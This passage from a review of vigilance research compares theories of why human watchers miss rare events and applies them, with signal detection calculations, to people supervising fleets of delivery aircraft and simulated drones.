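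Measurements of blood flow offer more direct evidence. An ultrasound probe held against the side of the head by a headband measures how fast blood moves through the middle cerebral artery, which carries about 80% of the blood flow in each half of the brain. Blood generally moves faster during mental work than at rest.

In an experiment by Mayleben and colleagues (1998), people watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes. One group looked for pairs in which one line was slightly taller than the other. The other group looked for pairs in which both lines were 3 mm taller than usual, which they could judge only from memory. Detections and blood speed fell together in both groups, but blood speed was higher overall in the memory group, as the theory predicts for a more demanding task.

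A control group looked at the same lines for 30 minutes with nothing to detect, and the speed of blood flow in their brains held steady. This counts against falling arousal as the explanation, because the display was just as monotonous for them. Blood also moved faster in the right half of the brain than in the left, mainly in the memory task. A general change in blood pressure would not explain that difference.

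People who have a task can gradually stop attending to it, and their brains may then need less blood. Blood speed could therefore fall without any resource being depleted. Comparison with the controls does not rule this out, because they had no task to stop attending to.

Hitchcock and colleagues (2003) tested what happens when people don't have to watch continuously. Volunteers monitored a simulated air traffic display for 40 minutes, looking for aircraft on a collision course. In some groups, a recorded voice said "look" when a collision course was due within the next ten seconds (five display updates). Detection held steady when this cue was always reliable, declined when it was 80% reliable, and declined further at 40%. Detection was worst at the end of the watch among people who had no cues.

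When the aircraft were faint, blood speed in the right half of the brain ended in the same order. When the aircraft were easy to see, blood speed fell regardless of the cues. Warm and colleagues suggest that easy signals do not challenge the brain enough to produce a measurable effect. This explanation is not wholly convincing, because blood speed did fall measurably in that condition.

Shaw and colleagues (2006) compared sight and hearing. Every two seconds, people saw a bar of light or heard a burst of noise, and they had to detect the signals, about one event in 30, that were slightly shorter than the rest. Over 40 minutes, detections and the speed of blood flow in the brain declined at similar rates for both senses. But false alarms declined too, so the slower blood flow may have reflected a stricter criterion for reporting signals or lapses of attention rather than a loss of sensitivity.

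The clearest contrary result came from a shorter test, in which Helton and colleagues (2007) had people look for the letter O among similar shapes for 12 minutes, at about 57 shapes a minute. Detection declined, but the speed of blood flow and blood oxygen stayed level. Warm and colleagues suggest that 12 minutes may be too short for blood flow to change. If so, something other than a depleted resource caused the decline, or blood flow does not measure the resource that ran out.

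Chong and Baldwin question the use of blood flow as a measure of cognitive resources. Blood flow shows how much oxygen reaches brain tissue, but the tissue's oxygen consumption can change much less than blood flow does. Mental tasks alter local blood flow by no more than about 5%, and the brain's total energy use hardly differs between work and rest. They add that psychologists have not agreed on a definition of "cognitive resources" after decades of research, so almost any decline can count as depletion.

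Tests of working memory, the short-term store in which people hold and compare information, also give mixed results. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which accuracy declined more when people had to remember locations rather than other things, and more when a task required both spatial and verbal memory rather than only one. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites other studies in which memory load had no effect on the decline.

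The theory predicts that a fleet supervisor will tire from careful inspection even when nothing goes wrong. Comparing aircraft 12's battery level with a remembered figure should be more tiring than comparing it with the figure on the next line. A supervisor who waited for alerts and rarely read the list would save resources, as the volunteers with reliable cues did, but would miss anomalies that triggered no alert.

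### Underload and mindless routine

Robertson, Manly and colleagues argued that when people give the same response again and again, it becomes routine. They then continue the task without attending to it, and fail to notice an event that needs a different response.

Their test, the Sustained Attention to Response Task, reverses the usual arrangement. Digits appear one at a time, and the person presses a key for every digit except one, such as 3. The frequent key presses encourage a routine, and pressing the key for a 3 counts as an error. Klein and Feltmate report that people with more severe brain injuries made more of these errors, as did people who described more lapses of attention in everyday life. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) note in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that people also caught fewer of the critical digits when these were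 rarer.

These errors may have a simpler cause. Someone who presses quickly on every digit will sometimes press on a 3 before being able to stop, even while paying full attention. Klein and Feltmate cite a 2024 study that linked the errors to being too ready to respond and concluded that the digits are too easy to tell apart for a good test of vigilance.

Grier and colleagues (2003) tested the mindlessness account against resource theory. Some participants pressed a key for rare signals, as in an ordinary watch. Others, following Robertson's design, pressed it for every ordinary event and withheld the press for signals. If routine had made the task mindless, participants should have found it easy. Detection declined in both versions, and participants reported equally high workload and stress in each. However, ratings given after the watch describe the whole session, so they can't show what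 a person was attending to when a particular signal appeared.

Better support for underload comes from studies in which researchers made a task harder. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites one in which people performed better on an undemanding task when they also had a second task, and several in which more varied or engaging tasks improved performance. In another study, detection declined when mental load was low or high but not when it was intermediate. That pattern would reconcile underload with depletion, but later studies have not always reproduced it.

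Supervisors acknowledge alerts, although they do not press a key for every reading. A supervisor who has dismissed 40 brief radio-link warnings may dismiss the next one without noticing that the link has not recovered. Supervisors may also keep running their eyes down the status list without reading it.

### Mind-wandering and weakening control

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) tried to explain both kinds of evidence with one mechanism. In their account, which *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* sets out as six assumptions, a person has a fixed amount of attention, shared between the task and unrelated thoughts. The mind turns to unrelated thoughts unless executive control, the ability to direct attention towards a goal, keeps it on the task. This control weakens over time, so more attention goes to unrelated thoughts. Performance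 declines only if the task needs more attention than it still receives.

One theory is that supervisors have as much attention at the end of a watch as at the beginning, but direct less of it to the display.

Researchers test this with thought probes, which interrupt people at intervals to ask whether they were thinking about the task. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* describes how errors and reports of mind-wandering typically both increase over a session of Robertson's test. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, undergraduates took a ten-minute version of a similar test online. Accuracy fell, response times became more variable and mind-wandering increased. The increase in mind-wandering was associated with the decline in performance. The researchers measured accuracy with A′, so a change of criterion alone could explain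 the fall in accuracy.

Casner and Schooler used thought probes with pilots in a flight simulator. According to Gouraud and colleagues, the pilots followed a set approach to landing and had to report their position to a controller. Their minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system. The automation gave them time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated matters.

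In all these studies, each thought probe interrupts the watch, as Mackworth's telephone call did, so frequent probes may prevent some of the mind-wandering they are supposed to measure.

Evidence that executive control weakens is also limited. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* found that detection and executive control decline together, as the theory requires. But *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* calls the correlation between the two declines relatively small and cites another study in which control did not decline at all. It also calls the theory's explanation of why control should weaken rather abstract. In a reply to the 2016 paper by Thomson's group, Fraulini and colleagues (2017) also object to its unusual definition of task engagement.

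Some mind-wandering is deliberate. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance* describes two studies by Seli and colleagues in which people let their minds wander on purpose more often when the task was easy. Unintentional mind-wandering was more common in the easy task in one study and in the difficult task in the other. A person who deliberately thinks about something else still controls their attention and has decided that the task does not need all of it.

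A fleet supervisor who decides to daydream for a few minutes would usually be right, because it does no harm when the alert panel is empty and 20 aircraft are flying normally. The theory predicts a problem when the daydreams last long enough to delay the discovery of a draining battery, or when a subtle fault needs the supervisor's full attention.

### The cost of forgone alternatives

Kurzban and colleagues (2013) propose that the brain continually compares the value of continuing a task with the value of doing something else, usually without the person's awareness. As a watch becomes less rewarding, the alternatives look better and attention moves to them. In this theory, the feeling of effort reflects the value of what people give up by continuing, which can also explain why they rate a dull watch as hard work.

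If attention depends on value, rewards should maintain it. Massar and colleagues rewarded people according to their performance in a vigilance task. Chong and Baldwin report that these people performed better and stayed engaged longer than people who received no reward. The rewarded group's pupils were also larger before each trial, so the reward may have worked partly by raising arousal.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites a study in which rewards improved performance only for a short time. Even a short recovery would be surprising if attentional resources had completely run out, but if the decline depended only on value, the recovery should last as long as the reward does.

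One compromise theory is based on the brain's energy supply. Active brain cells use glucose, and neighbouring cells store a reserve of it as glycogen. On this view, the brain draws on the reserve only when a task seems worth the energy, which would allow a tired watcher to recover briefly when offered a reward. Nobody has yet shown that these reserves cause the vigilance decrement.

Resource theorists think Kurzban and colleagues misrepresent their theory by including in it a claim from social psychology that every act of self-control draws on a single store of willpower. Helton and Russell (2015) reply that resource theory concerns specific executive resources, not general willpower, so evidence against a store of willpower does not refute the theory.

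The theory predicts that bonuses may do little to keep fleet supervisors attentive, because anomalies are rare. Suppose the company pays $100 for each unalerted anomaly a supervisor detects, and one occurs every 21 shifts. Even a supervisor who finds them all earns less than $5 a shift, or about 60 cents an hour, from the bonus. That may well be worth less to them than using the phone on their desk. Volunteers in a laboratory, by contrast, can earn a reward every minute or two.

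### Hancock's objection

Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, argues that psychologists are wrong to treat the decrement as a failure of the watcher's capacity. Somebody else decides that the watcher must watch, what to watch and for how long, and often provides a poor display, so Hancock considers reduced attention a sensible adaptation to bad conditions. He compares the decrement to an iatrogenic disease, one that medical treatment causes. He holds designers responsible and wants them to create work that doesn't force people to monitor.

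Hancock's account is close to that of Kurzban and colleagues, since both treat the loss of attention as a reasonable response to an unrewarding task. Hancock adds that other people impose the task. Some evidence suggests that imposed conditions matter. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites research in which people performed better on a vigilance task when they could control its pace.

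Resource theorists had already argued that such tasks are common outside the laboratory. Warm and colleagues wrote in 2009 that automated systems depend on human vigilance in air traffic control, cockpits, baggage inspection and anaesthesia monitoring. Automation takes over the active part of a job and leaves a person to watch for failures, so people are forced to monitor in modern work as well as in experiments.

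*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* answers Hancock by showing that the decrement also occurs outside laboratories. Drivers of automated cars detect fewer critical events as time passes, even in realistic conditions, and researchers have found similar declines in surveillance and military monitoring. These findings don't refute Hancock's view of the cause, because designers and employers impose those monitoring tasks too.

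Fleet supervision has the features that Hancock criticises. A supervisor at Wing or Zipline chose the job and is paid for it, but did not choose how the display works or how rarely anything happens. His argument gives no reason to expect supervisors to avoid the decrement, but it does suggest that a company should ask whether a person needs to watch the status list at all before trying to make that person more attentive.

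### Tests between theories in 2025 and 2026

Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people spend about 12 minutes responding to some stimuli on a screen and ignoring others while also doing a tracking task in a driving simulator. The stimuli came at short intervals in some periods and long intervals in others.

If overload causes the decline in detection, performance should worsen mainly when stimuli come quickly; if underload causes it, mainly when they come slowly. If people move their attention to whichever task seems more worthwhile, performance should improve on one task while it declines on the other.

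The results varied between measures, and the decline began at different times, especially at the faster pace. Rann and Almor concluded that all three explanations have some support. Their design made this conclusion likely, because a mixture of declines and improvements fits at least part of each theory. All participants did the detection task alone before doing both tasks together, so the experiment can't show whether the second task reduced or worsened the decline.

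Other recent work supports a motivational explanation. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe a study by Drody and colleagues in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the decline in performance and the growing tendency to turn to other media. They interpret this as evidence against simple depletion. However, participants in the ten-minute online study rated their own motivation and interest. These ratings were associated with changes in mind-wandering and response times, but people may have found the test more interesting because their minds wandered less.

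*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) found that regular feedback reduces the decline by an amount that depends on the person's cognitive ability. Feedback provides no rest, so simple depletion does not readily explain why it helps. The role of ability suggests that motivation is not the whole explanation either.

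McCarley and Yamani have also revised their 2021 finding that watchers lose sensitivity. In a 2026 paper that Lupiáñez and colleagues cite, McCarley, Yamani and others report changes in bias, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity. That result is evidence against the idea that signals gradually become harder to distinguish, but it does not rule out depletion, since resource theorists also expect exhausted watchers to have lapses.

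Lupiáñez and colleagues doubt that any single theory will explain the decrement. Klein and Feltmate agree, and think that several causes often operate at once, to degrees that vary by task. In a quiet hour of fleet supervision, underload and the appeal of other activities seem the most likely causes, because the supervisor sets the pace and has few decisions to make. Depletion becomes more plausible when the fleet is larger or the display requires constant comparison from memory.

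### Predictions for a fleet

A company could learn something about the causes by giving the supervisor 20 more aircraft of the same type, adding a secondary task such as planning maintenance, or paying for each anomaly detected. The theories' predictions differ most for the secondary task, and the existing evidence is mixed. In the study cited for underload, a second task improved performance. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, which Gouraud and colleagues describe, people detected over 70% of faults when they monitored a simulated aircraft's engines manually. They detected far fewer when automation did the monitoring and they also had to steer and manage fuel. Detection did not fall in this way when supervising the automation was their only task.

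A trial of payments would have to count false alarms as well as detections, because the money gives supervisors a reason to report doubtful cases. The table applies each theory's mechanism to a supervisor who begins with 20 quiet aircraft.

| Cause of the decline | 20 more aircraft | A secondary task | Payment for detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling arousal | Little change if the new aircraft are quiet; better detection if they bring more activity | Better detection if the task is stimulating | Better detection while the prospect of payment keeps the supervisor alert |
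| Depleted resources | Steeper decline if the supervisor tries to check every aircraft as often as before | Steeper decline, especially if both tasks rely on the same kind of memory | A brief improvement at most |
| Mindless routine | Little change if the routine stays the same | Better detection if the task interrupts the routine | Little change unless the supervisor starts to check in a less routine way |
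| Mind-wandering as control weakens | Less attention to spare for other thoughts, but more harm from each lapse | Better detection if the task replaces daydreaming; worse if it takes attention the aircraft need | Slower decline if motivation strengthens control |
| Cost of forgone alternatives | Little change unless anomalies become frequent enough to make watching worthwhile | Worse detection if the task is more rewarding than watching | Better detection for as long as the payment outweighs the alternatives |

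## Experiments and calculations on very rare events

In Mackworth's clock test, the average wait for a signal was two and a half minutes. For a fleet, suppose that 20 aircraft all fly throughout an eight-hour shift, and that each has a hypothetical rate of one anomaly per 1,000 flight hours.

20 aircraft × 8 hours ÷ 1,000 hours per anomaly = 0.16 anomalies per shift

That is about one anomaly in six shifts. If the software flags 95% of anomalies, the supervisor has to notice the other 5% unaided. Such an anomaly would occur about once every 125 shifts, or once every six months for someone who works five shifts a week.

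These are averages, and individual supervisors' experience would vary widely by chance. If anomalies occur independently, 37% of supervisors would have no unalerted anomaly in 125 shifts, and 14% would have none in 250 shifts, about a full year.

The wait for an unalerted anomaly depends heavily on the share of anomalies the software announces. If it announces 90%, an unalerted one comes about every 62 shifts. At 99%, one comes every 625 shifts, or about two and a half years. At 95%, with 4,800 inspections a shift, one inspection in 600,000 is the first to show an unalerted anomaly, a sixth of the rate of one in 100,000 assumed in earlier examples.

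Some automated systems fail even less often than this. Gouraud and colleagues cite research on operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours, who tend to underestimate the chance of an error and trust the system too much. Twenty aircraft that reliable would produce one anomaly in 62,500 shifts, far more than anyone works in a career.

### One automation failure in half an hour

Experimenters cannot easily keep volunteers waiting 125 shifts for a rare event. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman came closer than most to the fleet supervisor's situation by giving people only one failure to find.

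Molloy and Parasuraman used a flight simulation with three tasks: keeping the aircraft on track, managing its fuel and monitoring its engines. One group did all three at once, a second only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task instead of the simulation. Sessions lasted 30 minutes. They compared how many people detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes with how many did when it came in the last ten.

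More people detected an early failure than a late one, both among those who did all three tasks and among those who did the simple vigilance task. People who only monitored the engines detected early and late failures equally well.

People doing all three tasks also detected the automation's single failure less well than they detected engine malfunctions under manual control. The comparison is probably confounded, because there was apparently more than one malfunction to find under manual control. People may have done better in the manual condition because they were in control, because they encountered malfunctions more often, or both.

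A supervisor who only watches the fleet is most like the group that showed no decline. That result is not enough to conclude that such a supervisor is safe, because the test lasted half an hour, a sixteenth of a shift, and the simple vigilance group declined even though it also had only one task. Perhaps the engine display gave people enough to look at to hold their interest, while the simple task did not. A company that fills the quiet hours with paperwork may make its supervisor more like the group that declined.

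### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists who study visual search have much more data on rarity. In a search experiment, a person looks through an image for a target, reports whether it is there, and moves on to the next image. The image stays in view until the searcher has finished with it, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* identifies as the main difference from vigilance experiments, where people look for passing signals. A status list stays in view in the same way.

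In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Researchers have found the low prevalence effect in many kinds of search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists studies with letters, simple lines, moving displays, driving hazards, baggage images, mammograms and skin lesions.

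In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe report a similar difference among working radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, half of them with cancer, and missed 12%. The rarity of cancer in routine screening is the most likely explanation, but the later readers also knew they were in a study and may have looked harder.

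Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a prevalence between 1% and 30% with one between 40% and 60%. People's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at the lower prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity differed by an average of only 0.13 standard deviations, and the interval included zero. Baddeley and Colquhoun had found the same pattern in a vigilance task.

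The estimate of 1.8 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, as happens when researchers publish striking results but not weak ones. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of about 140 eligible comparisons because the publications did not report enough data.

### Ultra-rare targets

Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few had them in less than 1%. Ordinary experiments rarely go lower because they would take too long. At 1% prevalence, a person has to search 2,000 images to encounter 20 targets.

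Mitroff and Biggs studied very rare targets using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), they analysed millions of searches. The game had 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

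A game differs from a job, and the very rare items probably differed from the others in more than rarity. Players had less chance to learn what they looked like, and some of the items may also have been harder to see. Fleet supervisors share the first problem, since they get little practice at recognising a fault that occurs once in two years.

The rarity of a particular item mattered in the game even though players, like fleet supervisors, had plenty of other things to find. A supervisor who deals with a weak radio link every day may be no better prepared for a rare problem such as a draining battery.

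Mitroff and Biggs described the relation between frequency and detection as logarithmic, so each tenfold fall in frequency reduces detection by about the same amount. Caruso and colleagues instead found a roughly straight line, on which each extra percentage point of difference in prevalence added about 0.05 to the criterion shift. The two descriptions have very different implications for fleets. A fall from 1% to 0.001% is a change of about one percentage point, so it hardly matters on the straight line, but on the logarithmic curve it is three tenfold falls and reduces detection about three times as much as a fall from 10% to 1%.

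The logarithmic curve is a better guide than the straight line. The two are hard to tell apart between 2% and 5%, where most of the search experiments lie, and only the game provides much data below 1%. Signal detection theory also predicts a logarithm, as the derivation below shows. Neither the search experiments nor the game tested events nearly as rare as one in 600,000.

### Feedback

In many search experiments, participants receive feedback after every image on whether they were right. When targets are rare, almost all of this feedback confirms that there was no target. Caruso and colleagues found that the feedback increased the criterion shift by nearly one standard deviation.

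The low-prevalence effect sometimes disappears without feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Song and Wolfe in which people watching for road hazards showed the effect only when they received feedback. Lyu and colleagues found the same when novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. In some tasks where people sort items into categories, the effect even reverses. As one category becomes rarer, people who get no feedback start to count more doubtful items as belonging to it.

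A fleet supervisor gets little immediate feedback. For example, nobody confirms seconds after the supervisor glances at an aircraft's battery level that the battery was sound. Laboratory experiments may therefore exaggerate how strict a supervisor's criterion becomes. However, the supervisor does learn from each safe landing, a few minutes later, that there was nothing to report.

People can also learn that targets are rare without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), gave no feedback and still found a large rise in misses, but they announced on the screen before every 200 images how common targets would be. If expectation is what changes the criterion, an announcement or a year of quiet shifts should change it as much as feedback does.

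### Slips of the finger and stricter criteria

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that after a long run of correct "absent" answers, people give up each search sooner, before they have time to find a target. Fleck and Mitroff thought that people often see the target but press the "absent" key before they can stop themselves.

To test this, they had 20 young adults search for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among grey, blurred pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Each person searched 1,400 arrays in about 80 minutes. Half had an extra key for reversing their previous answer. The d′ and criterion values in the table come from applying the formulas given earlier to the group averages for people without that key.

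| Targets present | Misses without correction key | Misses with correction key | False alarms without key | d′ without key | Criterion without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The correction key removed most of the extra misses. Before making corrections, people who had the key missed 27% of the rarest targets, which means many of these misses were slips. On average, people answered 231 milliseconds faster just before a miss than just before a hit, which is consistent with haste causing the misses.

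Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that prevalence does not affect errors when people can correct them is too strong. Even with the correction key, misses rose from 4% to 10%. With only ten people in the group, a real rise of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

The figures for people without the key also look like a change of criterion, because sensitivity is the same in all three rows while the criterion rises steadily. The d′ in the last row depends on only about six false alarms among ten people, so the match is less exact than it appears. The formulas cannot separate reluctance from a habit of pressing "absent", because both reduce hits and false alarms.

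Other experiments suggest that slips are not the whole explanation. In one that Fleck and Mitroff mention, Wolfe and colleagues penalised people for answering too fast, and misses stayed high. Fleck and Mitroff reply that the penalty gave people a second task and may not have slowed them enough. In *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015), Hout and colleagues tracked eye movements during ordinary searches. They also used tasks in which images flash past at a pace set by the experimenter, so nobody can end the search early. They attribute part of the effect to perception itself.

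The dispute matters for fleets because, if slips and early quitting were the only causes, rarity would pose little danger to a fleet supervisor. A supervisor does not press a key for every normal line, so slips are a danger mainly when dismissing alerts. Early quitting is also hard to define when there is no separate image to finish searching. As Paavola and Moore (2025) observe in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, standard experiments use still displays, while someone like a lifeguard watches a changing scene continuously.

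The low-prevalence effect also occurs in moving displays. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect in these displays to how strongly an item has to register before the searcher acts on it, which could also apply to a status list. Attention also contributes to the effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reduced misses by adding test images with known targets. People directed their attention towards features of the targets they had often seen in the tests, which helped little with other targets. Their criterion for reporting a target did not change.

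### The best criterion for a rare event

A stricter criterion for rare events is not necessarily a mistake. Signal detection theory can say what a perfectly rational supervisor would do.

Each inspection gives the supervisor some amount of evidence, *x*, that something is wrong. For normal items, *x* follows a standard bell curve centred on 0. For anomalies, it follows a curve of the same width centred on d′. Let *p* be the prevalence, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. The supervisor should report whenever silence has the higher expected cost:

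*p* × f₁(*x*) × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × f₀(*x*) × cost of a false alarm

Here f₁ and f₀ are the heights of the anomaly curve and the normal curve at *x*. Dividing both sides gives a rule about their ratio. Report when

f₁(*x*) / f₀(*x*) > β, where β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio on the left is exp(d′*x* − d′²/2). Taking logarithms, the supervisor should report when *x* exceeds d′/2 + ln(β)/d′. The criterion *c* counts from the midpoint between the curves, which is d′/2, so the best criterion is

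*c* = ln(β) / d′

The hit rate is Φ(d′/2 − *c*) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − *c*), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the bell curve into a proportion.

Take a supervisor with a d′ of 3, who can tell normal items from anomalies well:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion | Hits | False alarms | False alarms for each hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
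| 50% | 1 | 0 | 93% | 6.7% | 0.07 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.5 | 49% | 0.12% | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.3 | 21% | 0.007% | 0.34 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.8 | 77% | 1.2% | 15 |

The supervisor's eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in the first three rows. Hits fall from 93% to 21% only because anomalies are rarer. These rows treat a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, so when nearly everything is normal, the supervisor makes the fewest errors by reporting only the clearest cases.

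The last row weights a miss 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, which is more realistic when a false alarm delays a parcel and a miss may let an aircraft crash onto a street. The hit rate recovers to 77%, but with 15 false alarms for every anomaly found. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes the same tradeoff for automated alerts, where a designer who keeps misses low when hazards are rare has to accept many more false alarms, and people may then start to ignore the alerts.

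People shift their criterion in the recommended direction, but by less than the formula gives. The criterion rose by about 0.8 from the 50% condition to the 2% condition of Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. With a d′ of 3.7 and unchanged pay-offs, the formula gives a rise of about 1.0. People also respond to pay-offs. Rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*.

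### What the calculation leaves out

The fleet's rate is one unalerted anomaly in 600,000 inspections. At that rate, if misses and false alarms are weighted equally, the same formula predicts that an optimal supervisor with a d′ of 3 would detect only 0.2% of these anomalies. Restoring the hit rate to 77% would require weighting a miss 60,000 times as heavily as a false alarm. The supervisor would then raise about 56 false alarms a shift, or one every nine minutes, which few companies would tolerate.

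Treating each glance as a separate decision causes the problem. A supervisor watches continuously, and a battery that drains too fast looks suspicious again two minutes later. If the drain lasts ten minutes, the supervisor sees it five times before deciding. If the errors in the five looks are independent, the combined d′ is 3 × √5, or 6.7. A shift now has 960 decisions, each covering ten minutes, and about one in 120,000 involves an anomaly. Even if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion then gives 95% hits and almost no false alarms.

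That figure is optimistic, just as 0.2% is pessimistic. Five looks at the same faulty sensor repeat the same error, so they add much less information than five independent looks would. The supervisor also has to remember the earlier looks, which is hard with 20 aircraft. Still, the comparison shows how much it matters whether an anomaly lasts and whether the display keeps its history.

The model also assumes that the supervisor knows the prevalence. But after 125 shifts without an unalerted anomaly, a supervisor can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 42 shifts, so the rate could be one in 50 or one in 5,000.

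The formula also does not cover anomalies nobody has seen before, because it requires a curve for the evidence an anomaly produces, and a supervisor has no such curve for the marquee in the back garden. A person might notice something odd without knowing what kind of fault it is, but d′ for that fault is then unknown. The model also applies only when the supervisor is looking, since someone whose thoughts are elsewhere detects nothing, whatever the criterion.

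### Low detection from the start and decline over the shift

Rarity and time on watch can both cause supervisors to miss anomalies, but they call for different remedies. Suppose one supervisor detects 40% of unalerted anomalies in every hour of the shift, while another's detection rate falls steadily from 70% in the first hour to 10% in the last. Both average 40%. Halving the shift would raise the second supervisor's average but not the first's, because the first applies the same strict criterion from the start of the shift.

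The search experiments mostly concern the first kind of problem. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, half the participants began with the rarest targets and half ended with them, and the order made no systematic difference. Participants also took breaks after every 200 images. Their misses were therefore linked to the rarity of the targets rather than to when the rare block came in the session.

Molloy and Parasuraman's three-task group showed signs of both problems.

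The effects of rarity and time on watch can also be hard to separate in practice. A new supervisor who still expects frequent anomalies may become stricter during a shift about what counts as one, as laboratory volunteers do. This looks like an effect of time on watch, but the cause is the rarity of anomalies.

### Why rare events hide a decline

If each person faces only one critical event, each provides a single hit or miss. An experimenter therefore cannot compare the same person's early and late performance and has to compare two groups instead, so differences between people add noise to the result.

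Suppose 16 of 20 people detect a failure early in a session, and 12 of another 20 detect the same failure late in a session. A drop in detection from 80% to 60% would be serious, but even if time on watch made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

If each person faces only one event, an experimenter needs about 82 people in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a real fall in the detection rate from 80% to 60%, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. Confirming a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 294 people in each group. Mackworth could see a drop of roughly that size with far fewer people because each of them had about 12 signals every half hour.

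Giving each participant more events makes the experiment less realistic, because after one failure the participant knows that the automation can fail and watches for the next. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested whether participants detected a single automation failure over three sessions, which is long for a laboratory experiment but much shorter than a fleet supervisor might wait. If a supervisor encountered one unalerted anomaly every 125 shifts, observing 20 would take 2,500 shifts, or ten years.

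Results from experiments with frequent targets can't safely be applied to rare ones, because people who see many targets are more willing to report one, as the stricter criteria for rare targets in the meta-analysis show. Fleck and Mitroff had hoped that experimenters could use frequent targets if they let people correct themselves, which would work if rarity raised errors only through slips.

A company could pool its own records, but they accumulate slowly. Fifty supervisors who each work 250 shifts a year would together face about 100 unalerted anomalies a year, which is 12 or 13 a year for each hour of the shift. Collecting 82 from the first hour and 82 from the last would take between six and seven years, and the aircraft, the software and many of the supervisors would have changed by then. The records would also be incomplete, because a draining battery that nobody notices may leave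 no trace if the aircraft still gets home.

Such records also omit false alarms unless the company logs every needless recall. Without false-alarm data, researchers cannot distinguish a change of criterion from a loss of sensitivity.

Researchers can learn more from each event by recording how long a person takes to respond, not just whether they respond. They can also measure behaviour that happens constantly, such as where supervisors look. Gouraud and colleagues cite studies in which operators looked at the raw readings less often when automation was in charge than when they had manual control. An eye tracker could show within a single shift whether a supervisor checks the status list less as the hours pass, but not whether a supervisor who looked at aircraft 12's line recognised that the battery was failing.

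## Simulations of one operator supervising several uncrewed aircraft

Unlike a volunteer watching Mackworth's clock, a fleet supervisor has several aircraft to watch and usually something to do. Some researchers have therefore built simulators in which one person handles several vehicles using a map, a message box and an automated planner. These simulators are closer to fleet work than the clock is, but their events are still thousands of times more frequent than unalerted anomalies in a reliable fleet.

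### Two hours with four simulated aircraft

Wohleber and colleagues (2019) had 131 psychology students each supervise four simulated military aircraft for two hours, after about an hour of training. They kept the work light to bring on passive fatigue.

Software chose the routes and flew the aircraft. As the aircraft passed their targets, images arrived in two queues, 60 in each over the session. In the easier task, the student counted the green diamonds among 19 to 26 symbols. The software highlighted one of eight possible answers, and the student had 30 seconds to confirm it or pick another. In the harder task, a photograph showed two to seven tanks. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in proportions and gun barrel length. The software put red squares around the tanks it classified as enemies and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had 20 seconds to accept or overrule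 the recommendation.

The software's recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for 67 of the students and 60% of the time for the other 64. A review of 20 earlier studies had found that automation less than about 70% reliable is worse than none. Out of 120 recommendations, about 16 were wrong in the first group, or one every seven and a half minutes. In the second group, about 48 were wrong, or one every two and a half minutes, which is about as often as double jumps came in the clock test.

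The students also had smaller duties. They clicked on unidentified aircraft and warning lights, answered typed questions, checked pairs of digits and listened for a call sign. Altogether, they had to respond to something about twice a minute.

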